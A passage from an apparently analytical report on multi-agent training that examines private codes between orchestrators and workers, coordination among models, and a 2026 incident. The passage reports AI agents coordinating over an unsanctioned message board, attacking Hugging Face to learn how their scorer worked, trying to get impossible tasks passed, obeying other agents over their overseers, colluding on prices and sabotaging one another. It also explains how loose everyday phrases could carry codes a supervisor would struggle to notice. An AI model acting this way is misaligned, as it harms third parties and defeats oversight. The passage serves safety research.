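Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the starting model, β sets the penalty's strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference used earlier on ReMA's messages.

Suppose a manager can give an instruction in plain language or in a private code, and its worker understands both. The starting model uses the code with probability p₀ and the trained one with probability *p*. Let Δ be the extra reward that the code earns over plain language. At the best value of *p*, a small change no longer improves the objective, which gives

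Δ = β × [ ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) ]

Rearranged, this is a simple rule for the odds of the code against plain language:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(Δ / β)

With any number of possible messages, the best policy gives each message a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(R / β), where R is that message's reward.

If the code starts at 1% and plain language at 99%, the rule gives these probabilities for the code after training:

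| Extra reward for the code | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% | Almost 100% |

With equal rewards, the odds of using the code rather than plain language stay at 1 to 99. In the older experiments, by contrast, agents started without a language and settled by chance on one of the equally good codes. An extra reward of 0.5 for the code at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148, which makes the code about 1.5 times as likely as plain language.

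Agents could also earn more reward by being brief, because Jha and colleagues' shared reward deducts up to a quarter of a point for token use. At β = 0.1, the probability of a code that avoided the whole deduction would rise from 1% to 11%.

The example favors the code by assuming that the worker already understands it. In the two-word game, if the worker reads the words in their ordinary sense 95% of the time, the reversed code earns a reward of 0.05 and the ordinary one earns 0.95. The extra reward is then −0.9, and the code almost disappears. A private code has to survive this stage, when the worker doesn't yet understand it, before its brevity can be an advantage.

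The penalty does much less to limit a phrase that is already common. If the starting model would write "check this briefly" 30% of the time in some situation, an extra reward of 0.1 at β = 0.1 raises that to 54%. The same extra reward raises a code that starts at 1% to only 2.7%. The conventions most likely to persist despite the penalty therefore use everyday phrases with loose meanings, which a supervisor would find hardest to notice.

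Unlike the fluency reward in the translation game, this penalty depends on the task. It compares a message with what the starting model would have written in the same situation, so translating the French word for "child" as "punk" would incur a large penalty even in a fluent sentence.

The rule describes where training would end if it reached the exact optimum with the partner held fixed. Real training may stop somewhere else, as it did when the translation agents settled on poor English that also gave poorer German. A code that initially appears in about 1% of rollouts may, by chance, be sampled too rarely for training to reinforce it. When both agents learn, the extra reward from using the code also changes as the worker gets used to it.

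Some training recipes have no fixed anchor. Kimi K2.5, for instance, penalizes distance from the previous policy rather than from the starting model, so small advantages can compound. If each round of training reached its optimum, an extra reward of 0.05 at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the code by 1.65 per round, raising its probability from 1% to 60% after ten rounds. Other recipes set β to zero, in which case, under the formula, only the reward can preserve plain language.

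### Shorthand that a new partner can follow

People who talk repeatedly about the same things also shorten their messages, and others can still understand them. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give the example of a visitor who first hears "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" and next time only "on the patio". They trained a model to shorten its messages in the same way.

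In their game, a speaker describes one of four images and a listener has to pick it out. Each image comes up five times, and both players can see the earlier turns. During training, the speaker wrote four descriptions at each turn, and a fixed listener model guessed from each. Training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. This is close to rewarding an orchestrator for success while penalising it for the tokens it uses.

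The trained speaker then played with people, using images it had not seen in training. During a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' accuracy rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison models. Results on the photographs were similar when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which comes from a different model family.

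The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game, and GPT-5-mini's guesses were close to chance when the speaker was trained only for brevity.

This speaker passes the newcomer test, although it trained with only one listener. This is probably partly because the listener's weights never changed, so the two could not develop a code together. The way the speaker shortened its descriptions also matters, because it reused words from its own earlier descriptions, which each new listener had seen in the same game.

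A shorthand can be stored in the conversation or in the models' weights. If it comes from the conversation, anyone who reads the log from the beginning can work out what "the patio" refers to. If two models learned it over thousands of earlier rollouts, it is in their weights and the log contains no explanation. Many subagents start with only a written task and no shared history. An orchestrator cannot develop a conversational shorthand with such a subagent, so any unexplained shorthand that worked between them would have to be in the weights.

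In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models without a partner. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words. From these they built pairs of continuations, one using the shorter phrase and the other repeating the longer phrase, and trained the models to prefer the shorter. To keep the models from abbreviating too early, they added pairs that favour the full phrase at the first mention.

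Their loss applies the relation between reward and probability in reverse, by treating β × ln(π / π_ref) as the reward of a piece of text. Raising a phrase's probability above its starting value therefore counts as rewarding it.

In a word game with a GPT-4o-mini listener, a Gemma model shortened its messages by 26% over six rounds, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and a Llama model shortened its own by 14%. The listener's accuracy rose over the same rounds. The models had learned to shorten messages from human dialogue and had no partner to adapt to during training, so the listener's success is less surprising than it would be after joint training. Human speakers shortened their messages further, to 17.3 characters, which suggests that a message can become very short and still be easy for an outsider to follow.

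### Partners that had never trained together

Several experiments pair language models from different companies. None of these pairs had trained together, so a poor result cannot come from a private convention learned in joint training. The experiments show how well models work with unfamiliar partners before any joint training.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. Out of a maximum score of 25, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. When one Grok-3-mini agent joined a team of o4-mini agents, the score was between those two averages.

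In contrast, older agents trained from scratch on Hanabi scored about 24 with their own partners in the two-player game but did much worse with unfamiliar ones. Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because it covers only one pair of models. The language models also scored far lower than the older agents had with their usual partners, so their scores had less room to fall.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on an easier task, solving small mazes. Two agents each saw about half the cells and had to agree on every move. Most models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

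Two agents with identical weights can still use different conventions. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. Both conventions are normal, and neither agent had stated which it was using.

Results with mixed pairs depended on which model sent the first message. On a scale where 1 means reaching the exit, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The second model tended to copy the first one's style, and o3's opening messages set out a coordinate system. A single opening message from o3 raised the score considerably, even when a weaker model replaced it immediately afterwards.

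Model family also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from the stronger GPT-4.1. Pairing Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-mini gave worse results than pairing either model with a copy of itself. A researcher who replaced a trained subagent with one from another family could mistake a similar loss for an effect of joint training.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a choice with no conventional answer. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, for a 5-point penalty, or send a signal without penalty by switching a light on or leaving it off. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

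If Alice and Bob have a shared code for the light, they earn 10. If each picks a code independently, they agree half the time and average zero. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so it is the better choice with a stranger.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "on" to mean cat, which worked well with another copy of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that there was no reason to prefer either meaning and then chose one, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

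Telling the models that their partner was a copy of themselves did not help. The share of trials in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It instead turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models do not always do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. Two programs written separately by the same model often used incompatible codes. One might list "on" before "off" and match them in that order to "cat" and "dog", while the other treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and arrived at the opposite code.

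The agents did better with a short set of principles for avoiding any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one, roughly a written version of other-play. With these principles, the agents playing cat and dog consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But they also made agents too cautious in games where a convention could form during play, because the agents kept taking the safe option.

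Language models play other games well with unfamiliar partners when the words point to one answer. In a game where players had to use the meaning of a hint to choose a card, models that played turn by turn matched human results. Pretraining gives partners a shared code where ordinary usage is settled, but they still have to guess about a light bulb or the order of two coordinates. Joint training is most likely to create private conventions where usage is unsettled, because the starting model has no strong preference to overcome.

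### The Conductor and its seven workers

Training an orchestrator with several workers should make it less likely to rely on the quirks of one. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to direct seven fixed workers. Three were commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four were open models, counting one Qwen model twice because it could run with or without extended reasoning.

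For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step gives a worker's number, a subtask in ordinary language, and a list of earlier answers the worker may read. The last worker's answer is the team's answer. The Conductor gets a reward of 1 if this answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if the plan is unreadable. It was trained using GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

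The Conductor averaged 77.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, its best worker. The wording of its instructions to workers seems to have helped. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to choose the same workers in about the same proportions but scored lower, and Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. The published instructions are plain. In one example, the Conductor asks one worker to develop an efficient algorithm for a counting problem, then asks another to implement it in Python.

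Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor further with a random selection of the seven workers for each question, to prepare it for users without access to every model. In tests, it did as well as before with only the commercial models. When limited to the open models, which it had rarely used until then, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

Both test groups came from the seven models used in training, although the paper describes this as generalising to arbitrary sets of workers. The test covers new combinations of familiar models, which is easier than working with a model the Conductor had not seen in training. Much of what the Conductor learned is also specific to particular models. On programming problems, for example, it came to use Gemini and Claude as planners and GPT-5 to write the final code. If someone replaced GPT-5 with a different model under the same number, what the Conductor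 learned about GPT-5 would be out of date.

The Conductor can sometimes adjust when a model does worse than expected, as GPT-5 did on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A version that could read the first result and write a second plan shifted work to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0.

Having a variety of workers gives only limited protection against worker-specific wording, because the Conductor chooses which worker it writes to. It could learn one phrasing for Claude and another for GPT-5. Hiding the worker's identity during part of training would force it to write instructions that any of them could follow. An easier check would be to reassign the subtasks in finished plans among equally capable workers and see whether the original assignments still do better.

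### A swap between jointly trained teams

None of these results can show whether an orchestrator and subagents develop a private convention when they learn at the same time. The Conductor's workers never learned, the image speaker had a fixed listener, and the players in the Hanabi, maze and light-bulb games were not trained together. The partner swap described earlier would be a better test, but the papers on M-GRPO, WideSeek-R1, Dr. MAS and LEAD-RL do not report one.

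The maze and light-bulb results show that such a swap also needs a comparison from before training. Suppose a researcher builds one team from Qwen models and another from Llama models, and trains each team jointly. The researcher then pairs each orchestrator with the other team's subagents, both before and after the training. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Own subagents | Other team's subagents | Loss from the swap |
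|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| After training, if the agents became more skilled | 75 | 67 | 8 |
| After training, if they also adapted to their partners | 75 | 55 | 20 |

A loss of 8 points after training would not be evidence of co-adaptation, because the two families already lost that much when paired before training. A loss of 20 points would mean that training had added 12 points of dependence on the familiar partner. Some of that dependence could have a harmless cause, such as each team dividing the work differently, so the researcher would still have to reword the instructions to check for a private convention.

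## OpenAI's multi-agent training and cooperation outside it

Agents may carry habits from team training into settings where they have no team. OpenAI believes this happened to some of its models, which learned to cooperate through an official tool and then sometimes cooperated without it. The company reached this view while investigating a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents it had meant to keep apart worked together to attack another company. The cooperation is well documented, but the claim that team training caused it is much harder to establish.

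### Cooperation with and without the tool

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that OpenAI already had a multi-agent team, which had contributed to the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that it trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a collaboration tool. A model can launch a small number of subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company turns these features on for only a fraction of its training and evaluation samples. Neither document explains how OpenAI rewards the agents in a team.

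OpenAI searched its past training runs and found rare cases of agents cooperating without the tool. Often one agent had left a note for itself, and another agent found the note and inferred that it was not alone. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as generalisation from team training, where cooperation increases reward, and that training then reinforced it.

There is some evidence that training reinforced unauthorised communication. OpenAI used automated monitors to review the agents' written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The steady overall rate suggests that this run did not create the tendency to communicate. Earlier team training may have created it, but OpenAI reports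 no comparison with a model trained without it.

The main model could also have learned to seek help from other agents more directly. During part of its training, its agents had access to an unsanctioned message board. An agent that found an answer it lacked on the board could earn a higher reward, and training would then make the model more likely to seek such help again.

This explains why agents ask for help better than it explains why they give it. In OpenAI's illustration of a typical message, an agent offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Such a trade can benefit both agents even if each earns only its own score. OpenAI does not name its training algorithm, but under GRPO, giving help without getting any in return can lower the giver's advantage. If one of four rollouts on the same task succeeds, its advantage is +1.73. If it also helps a second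 rollout succeed, its advantage falls to +1.

### The Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks and wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some agents risked or gave up their own scores to gather information for the others.

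Self-interest can explain much of this. Agents that face the same obstacle all gain from pooling what they know, even if each cares only about its own score. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
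| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that Sol made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

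The sacrifices are harder to explain, because training on individual scores should discourage an agent from throwing its own score away.

### Paying every agent for the group's answers

OpenAI may have trained groups of agents on a shared reward. Suppose five agents work on separate problems, and each receives a reward equal to the number of correct answers in the group. If three are right, all five receive 3, including the two that failed.

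Now suppose that each agent has a 20% chance of solving its problem. One of them can abandon its own problem to run an experiment, and the results would raise the other four agents' chances to 30%:

| Reward for the agent that could run the experiment | It keeps working | It gives up its problem |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.20 | 0 |
| The group's correct answers | 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 | 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 |

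Training on individual scores discourages the experiment, while training on the group's total encourages it. In general, if there are *n* agents, the volunteer has probability *p* of success, and each of the others gains Δ, the sacrifice raises the group's total when

(n − 1) × Δ > p

With five agents and *p* at 0.2, a sacrifice is worthwhile only if each of the others gains more than 5 percentage points. With 100 agents, about 0.2 points is enough. If all five agents succeed 80% of the time, a sacrifice is never worthwhile, because the other four can gain at most 20 points each, which only offsets the 80 points lost. Training would therefore teach agents to make sacrifices mainly on hard problems.

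The agents must also share most of the reward. When OpenAI trained five agents to play the video game Dota 2, it gave each a mixture of its own reward and the team's average, with a weight τ on the average. In the example above, the sacrifice lowers the agent's own expected score by 0.20 and raises the team's average by 0.04, so it increases the agent's expected mixed reward only if τ is above about 0.83.

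Subagents that share their orchestrator's reward, fully as in WideSeek-R1 or partly as in M-GRPO, would not learn the same trade-off. They submit no final answer, so they have no separate score to give up.

If the group-reward explanation is right, agents should help without being asked and make sacrifices when the others stand to gain enough. Consistent with this, agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. One agent decided to add a device that would report on the scorer after the agent had finished, reasoning that the report would be useless to itself but would help the "shared pool". Another, under pressure to end its own attempt, concluded that a sacrifice would give a higher expected total.

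However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own scores. When *p* is near zero, almost any benefit to the group justifies a sacrifice. An agent trained only on its own score would also have little to lose, so a slight inclination to be helpful would be enough to make it volunteer.

Agents that still had something to lose provide a better test. Agent 49903, which first proposed reporting on the scorer, later prepared a more ambitious experiment. It put the chance that the experiment would matter at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, and it called the experiment off. For an agent maximising the group's total score, a 5% chance of success would justify a 20% risk if success gave more than four other agents a correct answer. The agent's quoted reasoning doesn't include this calculation. It seems more likely that the agent was protecting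 its own score, or giving the others' scores only a small weight.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding, where an agent benefits from the others' work but puts all its effort into its own tasks. That fits a cooperative habit, but it is weak evidence for a shared reward, because a shared reward can allow agents to be lazy.

### Obeying instructions from other agents

A subagent can do well in team training by following the orchestrator's instructions without understanding how they help. If the team's success reinforces this behaviour, the subagent may learn to treat messages from other agents as orders. On a message board full of assignments, it might then obey an order to give up its own score, even though nobody had trained it to maximise a group's total score.

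This explanation predicts that sacrifices will follow instructions and pressure more closely than they follow benefits. Agents faced plenty of instructions and pressure. One agent, PHASEONE[big], appointed itself a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It told some agents to act as recruiters, who looked for others near the end of their budgets and urged them to run risky experiments. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay for two hours, and a recruiter pressed it to keep its promise. Before the delay, that agent had reasoned that it should obey the collective, but it later justified the sacrifice by the expected total, so even a single transcript can support both explanations.

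In a clearer case of obedience described by OpenAI, an agent paused before an action against Hugging Face because it recognised the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions.

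But obedience cannot explain everything the agents did. The first experiments with reporting on the scorer followed a suggestion, not an order, and several agents near the end of their budgets acted on it. Other agents ignored requests to pause, vetoed proposals or refused to join the attack. The obedience also may not come from team training, because developers train language models to follow users' instructions in nearly every setting, and a model might fail to distinguish a user from another agent. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

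The two explanations make different predictions when an instruction and a benefit come apart:

| Situation | Agent trained on the group's total | Agent trained to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice helps many, and another agent orders it | Sacrifices | Sacrifices |
| Sacrifice helps many, but nobody asks | Sacrifices | Keeps working |
| Another agent orders a sacrifice that helps nobody | Refuses | Sacrifices |

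Most of the recruiters' requests belong in the first row, where a sacrifice supports both explanations equally.

### Cooperation without team training

A capable model could also work out on its own that cooperation is useful, since the text it was trained on describes at length how people work together and make sacrifices for a group. On this view, the incident required only persistent agents, a shared problem and a way to communicate.

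OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to take part. This pattern is consistent with the explanation above, but does not favour it over a group reward, which would also teach agents to seek help on hard problems.

A better test would use a similarly capable model with no team training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, is not a suitable control because OpenAI says it trains its frontier models in general to use the collaboration tool. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour does not depend on anything unique to OpenAI. However, those companies may also train their models in teams.

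The closest comparison is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which studied groups of Claude models. In one experiment, 45 agents shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws. They specialised, built their own tools and found 266 flaws. Independent agents found 21, but they used about a quarter as much text and had instructions to search only the core of each project. Within those core areas, the two approaches used about the same amount of text per flaw.

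Agents cooperated much less well when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game. The older models produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflict mostly by not editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Making one agent the chief executive did little to help.

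Anthropic concludes that stronger intelligence does not by itself produce coordination. This counts against the idea that capability alone explains the incident, but the conditions were very different:

| | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Unsanctioned | Mostly through channels the researchers provided |
| Goals | Separate tasks with a common obstacle | A joint project, competing businesses or contradictory orders |
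| Main difficulty | Finding and sharing information | Often fitting work together or settling conflicts |
| Team training | Confirmed, but with an undisclosed reward | Not described |

Claude models cooperated quickly when their interests did align. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each seller to maximise its own profit and gave the sellers a private channel. They began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This resembles the agents pooling information about the scorer, and it required no concern for the group.

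In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. The agents sabotaged one another, but in several runs with the newer Mythos 5 they held a performance contest, and the losers gave up their own assignments. Giving up a goal as part of a settlement is different from failing a task on purpose to give others information.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may also be correlated across copies. Among 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Because copies tend to choose alike, that rate is much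 weaker evidence of a strong team spirit than it would be if the 533 decisions were uncorrelated.

### Why the cause remains open

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing team training. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report. They also could not run new experiments on that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

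A controlled study could start with three copies of one model. The first would train only on individual tasks, the second in teams where each agent is rewarded for its own score, and the third in teams where every agent is rewarded for the group's total. Researchers would then test all three in a harmless simulation with individual scores and a way to contact other agents. If only the third copy made sacrifices for others, that would suggest the group reward caused them. If only the two team-trained copies sought out partners and neither made sacrifices, team training would explain the communication but not the altruism. If all three behaved alike, neither kind of team training would be necessary for that behavior.

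The effect may also depend on the setting. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI does not report whether unauthorised cooperation also fell.

### Peers, coordinators and shorthand

The incident provides only indirect evidence about managers and workers. Most of the agents were peers with their own tasks, and PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator although its instructions did not assign it that role. OpenAI was also evaluating these models rather than training them, so a coordinator and its helpers could not change each other's weights and could adapt only through what they read and remembered.

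The agents nevertheless developed shared terms within days. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify it, and used "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared work. Newcomers could learn many of these terms from the board, so the shorthand was stored in the conversation, like the shortened descriptions in the image game.

Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context. They suggest that the agents shared an understanding because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The human investigators found many messages difficult to interpret without extensive context.

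This need not be a private convention learned in team training, since copies of one model may fill gaps in the same way without it. Researchers could test this by giving the same messages and task information to a version of the model from before team training and to an equally capable model from another company. If the earlier version interpreted the messages as well as the trained one, team training did not create the shared interpretation. If only the other company's model did worse, the agents were probably relying on tendencies common to their model family.
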